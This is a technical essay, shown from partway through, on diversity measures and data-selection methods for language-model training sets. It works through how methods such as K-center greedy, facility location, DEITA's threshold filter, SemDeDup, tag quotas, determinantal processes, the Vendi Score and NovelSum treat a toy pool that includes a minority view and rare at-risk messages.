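The compromise's share of the mixture depends on how the developer turns positions on the map into similarities. If the similarities are cosines and the compromise lies exactly halfway between the outer positions, then t = 2s² − 1. This makes 1 + t equal to 2s², which is never more than 2s, so the compromise always gets no share. Leinster and Cobbold's formula, which makes similarity decrease exponentially with distance, gives t = s² for a point halfway along a straight line. Then 1 + t − 2s equals (1 − s)², which is positive, so the compromise gets a small share, about 9% if s is 0.8. A compromise with arguments and vocabulary of its own would lie off the line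 between the outer positions and get a larger share, such as 20% if s is 0.8 and t is 0.7.

Ecologists have found the same effect in Rao's quadratic entropy, which corresponds to order 2. Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, showed that the measure can reach its maximum with some categories missing. Several mixtures can tie for the maximum, even mixtures with no categories in common. The behaviour at the maximum depended strongly on how they measured distance.

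*Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (Eguchi, 2024) gives an example with four species whose differences range from 1 to 3. The most diverse mixture consists of equal parts of the two species that differ by 3 and contains none of the other two.

### The oak and the pines

Leinster and Meckes argue that eliminating a species can increase diversity, though they admit this may sound shocking. They describe a forest with one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. If an eleventh species of pine arrives in the same numbers, pines dominate the forest even more, so it is reasonable to say that diversity has fallen. Removing the eleventh pine must then increase diversity. Diversity depends only on relative abundances, so removing a very ordinary species increases the share of less ordinary ones.

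The example is convincing for equal abundances, but it doesn't show that the best mixture has fewer pine species. Suppose the pines have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0 to the oak. Adding the eleventh pine lowers the order-2 diversity of the equal mixture from 1.32 to 1.30. But if a forester can choose the abundances, keeping all eleven pines and planting fewer of each raises the maximum diversity slightly, from 2.099 to 2.100. A pine species drops out of the best mixture only if it lies between other species as the compromise lies between the outer positions.

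The defence works well for texts that are like the eleventh pine. If a dataset has ten rewordings of one argument, an eleventh adds little, and the space is better used for something else. The defence is much weaker for the compromise on assisted dying. Someone who has read the cases for unrestricted access and for a ban has not read the case for limiting access to the terminally ill, which may rest on reasons that neither side gives.

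Leinster and Meckes say that anyone who places a high value on the distinctions between species should set low similarities between them in the matrix. But a developer who has never listed the positions on assisted dying can't lower the similarities between them.

### When every type keeps a place

Leinster and Meckes also identify cases where the best mixture includes every type. In one, the similarities come from a tree, such as a tree of evolutionary descent or a classification of topics, and the similarity of two types depends only on where their branches meet. The similarity matrix is then ultrametric, meaning that for any three types, the similarity of the first and third is at least the smaller of the other two similarities. The three positions on assisted dying break this rule, because 0.4 is less than 0.8. On a tree, no type lies between two others, so the best mixture cannot leave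 one out for being a compromise.

In the other case, all the similarities are low. They are low enough if each type's similarities to all the other types add up to less than 1. With five types, the average must then be below 0.25. With 1,000 texts, each a separate type, it must be below about 0.001, which is far lower than text embeddings usually give. A developer can lower the similarities by making them fall faster with distance, but then rewordings of one opinion also start to count as different types.

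The example pool is tree-like. Cooking and garbled text each have their own branch, and the three kinds of item about assisted dying share a third, on which the two views are closest together. Every type therefore appears in the most diverse mixture, which has a diversity of 3.13.

| Type | Share of the pool | Share of the best mixture | Maximum diversity without this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking help | 60% | 32% | 2.13 |
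| Majority view | 30% | 10% | 3.11 |
| Minority view | 6% | 10% | 3.11 |
| At-risk messages | 3% | 15% | 3.05 |
| Garbled text | 1% | 32% | 2.13 |

The minority view gets as much space here as the majority view, because the two are equally similar to everything else and their numbers in the pool don't matter. The share of at-risk messages rises from 3% to 15%. But almost a third of the training set would be rubbish, because rubbish resembles nothing else.

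Leaving out the minority view lowers the maximum diversity by only 0.6%, from 3.13 to 3.11. Practical methods rarely find the exact maximum, so one that came within 1% of it could also exclude that view altogether.

A developer also could not build the best mixture in a set of 100, because it requires 32 garbled texts and the pool has ten. The theorem assumes that abundances can be chosen freely. Leinster and Meckes point out that it can fail under constraints. For example, if the only choices are two collections whose diversity profiles cross, which one is more diverse depends on q.

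Eguchi studied a more realistic constraint, a fixed average for some trait across the community, with 101 species that he treated as having nothing in common. At order 2, the best mixture contained none of the species numbered 11 to 30, while at order 0.7 it contained all 101. He used a different limit for each order, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the formula gives a reason for the difference. At orders between 0 and 1, diversity rises at an unlimited rate when an absent species is first added, so the best mixture includes every species the constraint allows. A low order can therefore keep a type in the mixture after all when limited supplies or quotas restrict the choice, at least if the measure treats the types as wholly distinct.

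### When texts count as either the same or different

Many selection methods set a threshold and treat two texts as the same if they are closer than that, and as different otherwise. Every similarity in the formula then becomes 1 or 0.

Leinster and Meckes prove that the maximum diversity of such a matrix is the size of the largest set of types in which no two count as similar. One best mixture consists of equal amounts of the types in that set and none of the rest. If three types stand in a row and each resembles only its neighbours, the maximum is 2, and the only best mixture is again (1/2, 0, 1/2). With four in a row the maximum is still 2, but several mixtures reach it, including equal amounts of the first and third types, of the first and fourth, or of the second and fourth. These mixtures all score the same, so an arbitrary detail of the selection method can decide which types are kept.

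This describes the goal of a distance-threshold filter, which accepts a text only if it is not too similar to any text already accepted. Ideally, the filter ends with the largest possible set of mutually dissimilar texts. But if it happens to start with the middle of the three types, it rejects the other two and ends with one type instead of two. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the largest set, so developers settle for a set that the filter can't enlarge.

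The filter guarantees that every text it rejects lies within the threshold distance of a text it accepts. This is enough when the rejected texts are rewordings of a recipe. But in the example pool, if texts with a similarity of 0.8 or more count as the same, the filter can select only cooking, garbled text and the majority view on assisted dying. It can then leave out the minority view because it is similar to a text that argues the opposite, and the at-risk messages because they are similar to a text that calls for a completely different reply.

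### Copies and clones

Copies can distort a dataset, which is one reason to treat similar texts as the same. Leinster and Cobbold's diversity measures prevent this through a property called "identical species". Splitting a type into two identical types doesn't change the diversity if the total abundance stays the same.

Suppose an embedding gives the majority and minority views a similarity of 1 to each other and the same similarities to everything else. Only their combined abundance then affects the diversity score. A pool with 300 texts for the majority view and 60 for the minority view gets the same score as a pool with 360 and none, so a developer could replace every minority text with a majority one without changing the score.

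Voting theory has a similar principle called independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-duplicate of one candidate can't change which of the original candidates wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies this principle to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and an algorithm turns their choices into a score, called a reward, for each answer. The paper shows that the standard algorithm is vulnerable to near-duplicates because it ranks answers by their average win rate against the others.

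An invented case shows how this happens. Suppose 60% of people prefer a cautious answer to a frank one, 70% prefer the cautious answer to a humorous one, and 80% prefer the frank answer to the humorous one. The cautious answer has an average win rate of 65% and the frank one has 60%. Now add two near-copies of the humorous answer. The cautious answer's average rises to 67.5%, but the frank answer's rises to 70%, so the frank answer now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

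Procaccia and colleagues tested this with answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and simulated three kinds of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard algorithm gave romance the highest reward on the original data, but it favoured art after the researchers added near-copies. The case is artificial, and they say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

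Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Near-copies split one region and so share its weight. In an example on a square, three answers at corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third answer gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris test, the rewards for the three topics barely changed when the researchers used these weights.

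Here, two answers are approximate clones if they are close together and every rater values them almost equally. The proof assumes that raters value answers almost equally when the distance between them is small enough, so the algorithm uses only distances. Statements for and against assisted dying can be close together in an embedding, yet hardly anyone values them equally. They are not clones by the full definition, but the algorithm would still make them share their weight.

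Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) found in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that the remedy can also give completely different weights to two items that lie very close together. In the example on the square, the near-copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose their own weights, mainly for combining the results of many tests of AI models. They require that close neighbours have similar weights, that adding a clone leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged, and that every item have a weight above zero. The best mixture of three positions in a row fails the last condition.

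Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the requirement that a cluster's total weight stay fixed when it gains a clone, because under that requirement a small movement of the texts could change their weights suddenly. Suppose one text is far from three others that lie close together. If two of the three are almost identical, sharing weight among copies gives the distant text a half, the odd one of the three a quarter, and each of the near-identical texts an eighth. If the three are equally spaced, the distant text still gets a half, but the three get a sixth each. The weights differ this much even when the two arrangements are arbitrarily close to each other.

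Weights above zero help a minority view only if its texts stay in the set. A developer who can keep only 100 of the 1,000 items has to leave out the other 900, whatever their weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also leave it to the user to find suitable distances.

### Places in proportion to numbers

Proportional representation instead guarantees groups of similar items places in proportion to their size. If a developer selects 100 items from 1,000, each selected item represents ten. Any ten items that lie close together are therefore guaranteed one place, and 60 such items are guaranteed six. In the example pool, cooking gets 60 places, the majority view 30, the minority view 6, the at-risk messages 3 and garbled text 1.

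Here a group's number of places depends entirely on its size in the pool, which makes no difference to a diversity-maximising mixture. The rubbish shrinks from 32 places to one, which is a clear improvement. The minority view gets fewer places than in the best mixture, but its claim to them doesn't depend on how much it adds to a score. The at-risk messages get only three places, which are probably too few to teach a model how to respond. With a budget of 20, a group would need 50 items to be owed any places, so the 30 messages would have no claim.

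This guarantee also depends on the distances, because they determine which items form a close-knit group. Under one exact version of the rule, a selection is unfair if at least ten items are all closer to the same unselected item than to any selected one. Suppose a developer fills every place for assisted dying with texts for the majority view. The selection is unfair because all 60 minority-view texts are 0.1 from their nearest selected text but 0 from each other. It doesn't matter that 0.1 is small, since the rule depends only on which text is nearer.

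An embedding therefore only has to place texts that share a view closer to each other than to texts on the other side. A threshold filter would need it to place opposing views far apart to keep both. Some embeddings might not meet even the weaker requirement. If an embedding arranges texts by length and style, the minority-view texts will be scattered among majority-view texts of the same length and style. No ten of them will then share a neighbour that is closer to each of them than any selected text is, so the rule won't require the selection to represent them.

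### What a good measure should do

Since every guarantee so far has a weakness, another approach is to list the properties a measure of diversity should have. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, propose three axioms for collections of a fixed size. Monotonicity requires diversity to increase when the distance between any two items increases. Uniqueness requires it to increase when a duplicate is replaced with an item not yet in the collection. Continuity requires that diversity not jump when distances change only slightly.

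None of the 14 existing measures checked satisfies all three properties. Average pairwise distance, one of the most widely used, fails uniqueness. For 16 points in a square, it is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on top of one another at each corner. Points spread evenly over the square score 0.71. A developer who maximises this average will favour texts at the extremes and leave the middle empty.

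Leinster and Cobbold's measures satisfy monotonicity and continuity but also fail uniqueness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three points on a circle, compared by cosine similarity. The second point lies between the other two, 1.1 radians from the first and 0.4 radians from the third. Moving the second point onto the third makes it a duplicate, yet raises the diversity of order 2 from 1.53 to 1.70. Replacing a moderate position with a second copy of an extreme one can therefore improve the score.

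The Vendi Score fails monotonicity. In another arrangement of points on a circle, moving one point further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. A threshold filter is meant to find the largest set of mutually dissimilar items, and the size of that set fails all three axioms.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova then construct two measures that satisfy all three axioms. For each group size, from two items up to the whole collection, one of these measures finds the group with the largest product of pairwise distances, then adds up these products. A group that contains a duplicate has a product of zero, so adding duplicates can't raise the total. Finding the best groups is too slow for large collections, though it may be feasible for about 100 items. It is an open question whether a fast measure can satisfy all three axioms.

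Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, had already proposed similar axioms and built measures that satisfy them. Under his axioms, adding a copy changes nothing and adding anything new increases diversity. Computing his measures also requires going through the subsets of a collection, which would be slow for large collections.

Such axioms do not account for balance. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies uniqueness and continuity, its score does not depend on which items have duplicates. A collection with 99 copies of a text for one view and a single text for the other must therefore score the same as a collection with 50 copies of each. The minority view would have to be present, but one example would be enough.

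Dowden shows that if copies add nothing and diversity changes continuously, an example close enough to an existing one can add only a tiny amount of diversity. So if an embedding places two opposing views almost at the same point, any measure that satisfies these axioms will assign little extra diversity to a set that includes both.

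## What each selection method keeps from the same pool

A developer who has to choose 100 of the 1,000 items in the example pool needs a procedure as well as a definition of diversity. Researchers have proposed many procedures, most of which pick items one at a time, each using a different criterion to choose the next.

For this comparison, items of the same type can no longer be exact copies, so suppose any two of them have a similarity of 0.98 and therefore a distance of 0.02. The similarities between types stay the same: 0.9 between the two views on assisted dying, 0.8 between either view and the at-risk messages, and 0 between all other pairs. When several items tie, the developer picks one at random.

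### Random choice and the most distant items

Random selection, the simplest method, ignores the content of the texts. A random sample of 100 contains on average 60 cooking items, 30 majority-view items, 6 minority-view items, 3 at-risk messages and 1 garbled text. It has a 4% chance of containing no at-risk messages and about a 1 in 700 chance of containing no minority-view items. For a sample of 20, the chance of containing no at-risk messages rises to 54%.

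Random selection keeps the types in the same proportions as the pool, apart from chance variation. On average, a random sample of 100 contains 4.6 of the five types, according to Hurlbert's formula for the expected number of species in a sample.

A second method selects unusual items. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it Farthest. It adds up each item's distances to all the other items in the pool and keeps the items with the highest totals. In the example pool, a garbled text has a total of 990, an at-risk message 683, a minority-view item 647, a majority-view item 628 and a cooking item 412. The method keeps all 10 garbled texts, all 30 at-risk messages and all 60 minority-view items. These fill the budget, so the set has no majority-view or cooking items.

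The method selects the least ordinary items, in Leinster and Cobbold's terms. Here it selects items expressing the minority view over those expressing the majority view only because there are fewer of them.

Farthest ranks items by their distance from the pool but never compares them with the other items it has selected. The average distance between two items in its set is about 0.26, half the average in the whole pool, so the set is less varied than a random selection would be. Yang and colleagues saw part of this effect when they selected 10,000 examples from a real pool of 396,000. The items Farthest chose were far apart on average, but the average distance from an item to its nearest selected neighbour was 0.41, compared with 0.61 for a random selection.

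### Covering the pool

K-center greedy avoids this by comparing each candidate with the items already selected. It starts with a random item. At each later step it finds the distance from every remaining item x to its nearest selected item s, and adds the x for which this distance is greatest:

next item = the x with the largest min d(x, s)

The aim is to leave no item in the pool far from a selected one. In the example pool, the first three picks are a cooking item, a garbled text and an item about assisted dying, in some order, because these have nothing in common. If the assisted-dying item expresses the majority view, the at-risk messages are 0.2 from the nearest selected item and the minority view is 0.1 from it, so an at-risk message is picked fourth and a minority-view item fifth. Whichever item is picked first, the selection includes garbled text by the third pick and all five types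 by the fifth.

How common each type is does not affect these five picks. K-center greedy resembles Faith's phylogenetic diversity here because, on a tree-like pool such as this one, each step adds the item with the longest branch of its own. This protects a rare type well if the budget is large enough to reach the distance at which that type differs from its neighbours. With a budget of three, the set would contain only one of the three kinds of item about assisted dying.

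After the fifth pick, every remaining item is 0.02 from a selected one. Random tie-breaking then gives a set of about 58 cooking items, 30 majority-view items, 7 minority-view items, 4 at-risk messages and 2 garbled texts, which is close to a random sample. In a real pool, the remaining places would go to the types that vary most internally, which often include rubbish. If the garbled texts were 0.5 from one another, the method would take all ten of them before it took a second kind of item about assisted dying.

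Facility location also tries to cover the pool, but it counts how many items each pick would represent. The name comes from the problem of where to build warehouses so that customers have one nearby. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, use it in a method called QDIT. They score a selected set A by how well it represents the pool V:

d(A) = Σ max sim(a, v)

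The formula adds up the similarity between each item v in the pool and the selected item a most similar to it. At each step, the method selects the item that raises this total most.

| Step | Cooking | Majority view | Minority view | At-risk | Garbled | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 588.0 | 372.0 | 352.8 | 317.4 | 9.8 | Cooking |
| 2 | 0.02 | 372.0 | 352.8 | 317.4 | 9.8 | Majority view |
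| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 9.8 | Garbled |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.02 | At-risk |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Minority view |

Facility location first picks the most ordinary item in the pool, which Farthest would pick last. Once it has a majority-view item, the 60 minority-view items count as 90% represented and the 30 at-risk messages as 80% represented. The ten garbled texts are still unrepresented, so covering them adds more to the score than fully covering either group. After three picks the score is 970 out of a possible 1,000, although the set contains no minority view and no at-risk message.

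With a budget of 100, both still get in, and after the fifth pick every remaining item adds 0.02, as with K-center greedy. The final mixture is about the same. However, QDIT normally combines the gain in coverage with a quality score:

(1 − α) × gain + α × quality

The developer sets α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.7 and quality scores run from 1 to 5. The first at-risk message adds 5.4 to the coverage, while another cooking item adds 0.02. The method still picks the cooking item if its quality score is more than 2.3 points higher.

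Bukharin and colleagues checked their notion of diversity by looking at the main verb and its object in each selected instruction. In a set of 3,000 instructions, facility location gave more distinct verb–object pairs than random selection, and a more even spread, while selecting on quality alone gave fewer. This is evidence that facility location finds a range of tasks, but the check can miss differences in viewpoint, because instructions to argue for and against assisted dying can have the same verb and object.

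### Threshold filters and deduplication

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, use a threshold filter called Repr Filter to build the training sets for their DEITA models. They give each example a complexity score and a quality score, multiply the two, and sort the pool from the highest product to the lowest. The filter then goes down the list and accepts an item if the distance to its nearest accepted neighbour exceeds a threshold. It stops when the budget is full or the list ends. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, with a threshold of 0.9, which only makes sense as an upper limit on similarity.)

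With a threshold of 0.15, the filter accepts the best cooking item in the example pool and rejects the other 599 because they are only 0.02 away from it. It likewise accepts one item of garbled text and one at-risk message, since the at-risk messages are 0.2 from both views. The two views are only 0.1 apart, so the filter can accept just one of them. It accepts the view with the highest-scoring item and rejects every item from the other, whether that means the 60 minority-view items or the 300 majority-view items. If scores were unrelated to view, the filter would accept the minority view one time in six.

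Whose view survives therefore depends on the quality score that sets the order. To make their scoring models, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite examples several times, making the instructions more complex and the responses more helpful, detailed and creative. ChatGPT then ranked the versions, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict its scores. They scored conversations with several turns by adding up the scores of the turns. A side of the debate could thus be kept because its highest-scoring example happened to be a long conversation, without anyone deciding which side to keep.

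The filter selects only four items, against a budget of 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would add a fifth, from the other side of the debate. Below 0.02 the filter accepts everything, so the scores alone determine which 100 items are selected. The jump is abrupt because all the distances within types are equal here. In a real pool with more varied items, the filter would accept more from each type, but it would still reject any minority-view item within 0.15 of an accepted majority-view one.

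In a large pool, at-risk messages can be missed for a different reason. Liu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples from 300,000, and the filter stops once it has enough. A short, plain message with a short, kind reply may score so low on complexity that the filter stops before reaching it.

Using a threshold filter is like counting species after grouping anything within a certain distance into the same species. Bukharin and colleagues found that such filters do not necessarily increase diversity much, and consider them closer to deduplication.

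SemDeDup (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method for removing duplicates by meaning. NVIDIA offers it in its data-curation software, which, by the company's description, computes embeddings, groups them into clusters, calculates the similarity of every pair within a cluster, marks pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keeps one representative of each group of duplicates. It does not compare texts in different clusters, however similar they are.

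A common similarity threshold is 0.95, according to *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on web data for pretraining. In the example pool, this threshold leaves one item of each type, so both views remain but the number of items supporting each is lost. A threshold of 0.85 merges the two views, and one disappears. *CuraWeb* proposes a softer rule for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, because a fixed cut-off there discards too much valuable text. The two views have a similarity of 0.9, which is at the lower edge of that range.

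Someone also has to choose which example to keep from each group of duplicates. For the video data in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's team removed about 30% of the data with an approach based on SemDeDup and kept the highest-resolution video from each group. There is no similarly neutral criterion for choosing between two opinions.

### Quotas for clusters and tags

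A developer can also divide the pool into groups and take the same number of items from each, rather than measure distances between selected items. One method forms the groups with K-means, an algorithm that sorts embeddings into K clusters so that items lie as close as possible to the centre of their cluster. With a budget of n items, the developer picks n/K at random from each cluster. This favours balance, with each cluster counted as a species.

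The result depends on K. Suppose that when a cluster has too few items to fill its quota, the developer divides the unused places equally among the other clusters.

| Clusters | How the pool divides | Cooking | Majority | Minority | At-risk | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooking; assisted dying; garbled | 45 | 35 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | Cooking; majority view; minority view with at-risk; garbled | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
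| 5 | One cluster for each type | 22–23 | 22–23 | 22–23 | 22–23 | 10 |

With three clusters, the two views share a quota, and the majority view gets five places for every one that goes to the minority view. With five clusters, they get equal numbers. With four, the tightest clustering groups the minority view with the at-risk messages, although the minority view is much more similar to the majority view. This happens because k-means minimises the total squared distance to the cluster centres, and combining two small groups adds less to that total than combining a small group with a big one.

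Yang and colleagues divided a real pool into 1,000 clusters and calculated the Shannon entropy of each method's 10,000-example selection across those clusters. Converted to effective numbers of clusters, the entropies are as follows.

| Method | Effective number of clusters, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Quotas for 1,000 clusters | 936 |
| Random choice | 891 |
| Facility location | 873 |
| Repr Filter | 699 |
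| K-center greedy | 630 |
| Farthest | 92 |

Methods that select distant items draw heavily from sparse parts of the pool and take few examples from many of the other clusters. Farthest is by far the most extreme, as in the example. Quotas do well on this measure because it measures exactly what they are designed to achieve.

Another method divides the pool by tags. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label users' requests with their intentions, without giving it a list to choose from. It produced over 100,000 different tags, and the researchers deleted those that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. They then merged tags with different spellings, tags with similar embeddings and tags that almost always appeared together, and ended with about 6,600. They define a dataset's diversity as the share of these tags that it covers. This is a measure of species richness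 in which ChatGPT's labels and the researchers' filtering and merging determine what counts as a species.

The first step removed more than nine-tenths of the tags because they were rare. Many were surely noise or odd wordings, but a tag for an unusual kind of emergency would also be removed. No later step could restore it, because a selector that counts tags can count only the ones that remain.

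Lu and colleagues' selector goes through the requests from most tags to fewest. It keeps each request that adds a tag not yet covered in the current round. If it reaches the end of the list before filling the budget, it clears its record of covered tags and starts another round.

Suppose the tags for the example pool describe only topics and needs. Cooking items have the tag "cooking", items expressing either view have "assisted dying", and the at-risk messages have "assisted dying" and "personal risk". The ten garbled texts lose their tag because it appears fewer than 20 times. Each of the first 30 rounds takes one cooking item and one at-risk message, which covers two tags. Items expressing either view add no new tag until the at-risk messages run out. Each later round takes one cooking item and one item expressing either view. The final set has 50 cooking items, 30 at-risk messages, about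 17 majority-view items and about 3 minority-view items.

If ChatGPT had also tagged each argument as for or against legalisation, every round would take one item of each of the four types, and each type would get 25 places. The minority's share would rise from 3% to 25%, with no change to the texts, because the tags would now record positions.

### Determinants

Determinantal point processes were first developed in physics to describe particles that repel one another, and they make similar items unlikely to appear together. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, apply them to alignment data. The probability of selecting a set Y is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix:

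P(Y) ∝ det(L_Y)

If each item is an arrow, the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, so it is small when they point in nearly the same direction. For two items with a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². A cooking item and a garbled text have a determinant of 1. For a majority-view item and an at-risk message, it is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. For the two views, it is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the process is about a fifth as likely to choose that pair as a pair of unrelated items.

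Wang and colleagues can also multiply in a quality score for each item. A minority-view item would need a score 2.3 times that of a cooking item to overcome the penalty when the two compete for the place beside a majority-view item.

With a budget of two, then, the process strongly discourages selecting both sides of a debate, but with a budget of 100 it includes both. The usual procedure adds whichever item increases the determinant most, or reduces it least. Like K-center greedy, it takes one item of each type in the first five picks. After that, a second cooking item multiplies the determinant by 0.040, a third by 0.030 and a fourth by 0.027, so the procedure keeps choosing from the types it has used least. It ends with 23 cooking items, 22 from each side of the debate, 23 at-risk messages and all 10 garbled texts.

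A method that penalises choosing both views still gives them equal space, because it penalises a repeat within a type more heavily. This assumes that items of one type all differ from one another in separate ways. If two items were exact copies, the determinant of any set containing both would be 0.

Wang and colleagues also turn the determinant into a measure. Log determinant distance compares a dataset of N items with an equally large reference set R, in which the items are as different as possible:

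LDD = (1/N) ln(det R / det L)

A lower value means more diversity. If no two items in the reference set resemble each other, the value is 3.60 for the set just described, 3.64 for a typical random selection and 3.71 for the Farthest selection. The differences are small because all three sets consist mostly of near-repeats, which dominate the average, so a set with 22 minority-view items gets almost the same value as one with 6.

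The developer can reduce the penalty by raising γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance in Wang and colleagues' formula, as u does in Leinster and Cobbold's. For embeddings of equal length, the two views have a joint score of 0.33 when γ is 1. When γ is 10, they score 0.98, with almost no penalty.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score measures a finished set. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, wanted an effective number for collections that nobody has sorted into types, so that each text counts as an item of its own. They put the similarities of all n items into a matrix, divide it by n, and calculate its eigenvalues, λ. The score is

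VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is Shannon's formula, converted to an effective number, with eigenvalues in place of abundances. The eigenvalues add up to 1, and each shows how much of the collection lies along one independent direction. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that the eigenvalues equal the abundances when items in the same group are identical and items in different groups have nothing in common. This lets them put the eigenvalues into Hill's formula to get a Vendi score for every order q.

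When types do resemble each other, the eigenvalues combine their abundances. The three kinds of item about assisted dying have abundances of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.03. If items within a type are identical, the corresponding eigenvalues are 0.371, 0.012 and 0.008. The large eigenvalue reflects what the three kinds have in common, and the two small ones reflect how they differ. The Vendi Score of the pool is 2.25. If 60 more majority-view items replaced the minority view, it would fall to 2.15, a drop of 4%. Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 1 would fall from 2.10 to 2.08, so the Vendi Score is more sensitive to losing the minority view, though its drop is still small.

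Pasarkar and Dieng tested the scores on collections of coloured shapes. In one test with four classes, the original score of order 1 was about 3 because one class was very rare. They regard this as a failure, though it fits the meaning of order 1 in ecology, where each species counts in proportion to its abundance. For example, four unrelated classes with shares of 40%, 40%, 18% and 2% have an effective number of 3.06 at order 1. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images because these are more sensitive to rare items.

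This advice seems promising for minority views and rare emergencies, but it has a catch when every text is its own item.

| Order q | Vendi score, items within a type identical | Vendi score, items within a type 0.02 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.33 | about 650 |
| 0.5 | 2.82 | 37 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Infinity | 1.67 | 1.70 |

A small difference between two recipes creates a small eigenvalue, just as a rare type does, so the formula can't distinguish them. At low orders it gives both a lot of weight, and the pool has far more trivial differences than rare types. An ecologist can safely use a low order because someone has already grouped slightly different sparrows together. A developer who skips that step gets a score that mostly counts rewordings.

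### NovelSum and crowded regions

Yang and colleagues designed a score of their own, NovelSum, after concluding that existing measures neglect either the differences between examples or the way examples are spread over the pool. They calculate a novelty for each selected item x from its distances d to the other selected items y, and add up the novelties of all the items:

novelty of x = Σ (1/rank of y) × √σ(y) × d(x, y)

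The nearest item has a rank of 1, the next nearest 2, and so on, so close neighbours count most. The density factor σ(y) is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from y to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool, so it is large where the pool is crowded. If one item's neighbours are six times closer than another's, the same distance to the first item counts √6 (about 2.4) times as much.

The reason given for the factor is that pools contain many closely packed examples of mathematics and code, and two problems with similar wording may still teach a model different things. This is plausible for algebra. But the factor measures how many similar texts the pool contains and uses that as a proxy for whether small differences matter, so it favours common domains. It would also favour a heavily debated political question over one that few people raise, because the distance between the debated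 question's two sides would grow.

In the example pool, √σ is 2.24 for all the larger types and 0.92 for garbled text. Garbled text gets the low value because the pool has only ten such items, so the tenth neighbour of each is something unrelated. Any type with ten or fewer examples would get a low value for the same reason, including an emergency that appears only ten times in the pool.

Yang and colleagues also select data by repeatedly adding the item with the greatest novelty. From the example pool, this method selects roughly 40 cooking items, 15 from each side of the debate, 20 at-risk messages and all 10 garbled texts. The density factor doesn't exclude the garbled texts because it measures how crowded the area is around each item already selected, not around the candidate. A garbled text still counts as novel because it is far from the many selected items in crowded areas.

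### What goes into the comparison

The example assumes that every method uses the whole text, but many use only part of it. Bukharin and colleagues compute their embeddings from the instruction alone. If two examples pair the question "Should assisted dying be legal?" with opposite answers, their similarity is exactly 1, and the second adds nothing to the coverage. Lu and colleagues likewise tag only the request. These methods can reflect a minority view that a user expresses, but not one that appears only in the answer.

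Yang and colleagues include the response but use only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each example. Two answers that take opposite sides may therefore look the same if both begin with background. Before selection, they also removed examples shorter than 256 tokens, because short ones were often of poor quality and lay far from the rest. Together with a language filter, this reduced the pool from about 506,000 examples to 396,000. The length filter could remove a brief message from someone in distress, along with its brief reply, before diversity is measured.

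For some of their selections, Wang and colleagues instead describe each example by how training on its response would change the model's weights. Opposite answers to one question may change the weights in different directions even when the texts look alike, so this method could separate viewpoints better than topic-based embeddings do. They developed the method to improve instruction-following and did not test it on opinions.

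### Methods in current use

Researchers still use most of these methods, often as baselines for new ones. Yang and colleagues treated K-center greedy, Repr Filter, facility location and K-means quotas as the mainstream in 2025. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists clustering, determinantal selection and DEITA-style filtering among existing strategies. Its own method weights each example instead of keeping or discarding it, and uses a determinant to reward diversity. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that maximising the diversity term alone shifts weight to peripheral examples at the expense of most of the data, so they add a term that makes the weights more equal.

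Some methods use tags, but these are expensive to generate for a large pool. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) replace tags with concepts that a neural network extracts from the examples. Their method gives a set a higher score for covering more concepts, and each repeat of a concept adds less to the score. They tested it by selecting 50,000 examples from the data for Tulu 3, an open family of chat models. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) investigates whether selecting for diversity alone is enough. It is unclear how much the leading companies rely on any of these methods.

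The table shows how many items of each type each method keeps from the example pool. Where selection involves chance, the figures are averages. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Method | Cooking | Majority view | Minority view | At-risk | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total distance (Farthest) | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| K-center greedy | 58 | 30 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
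| Facility location, without quality scores | 58 | 30 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
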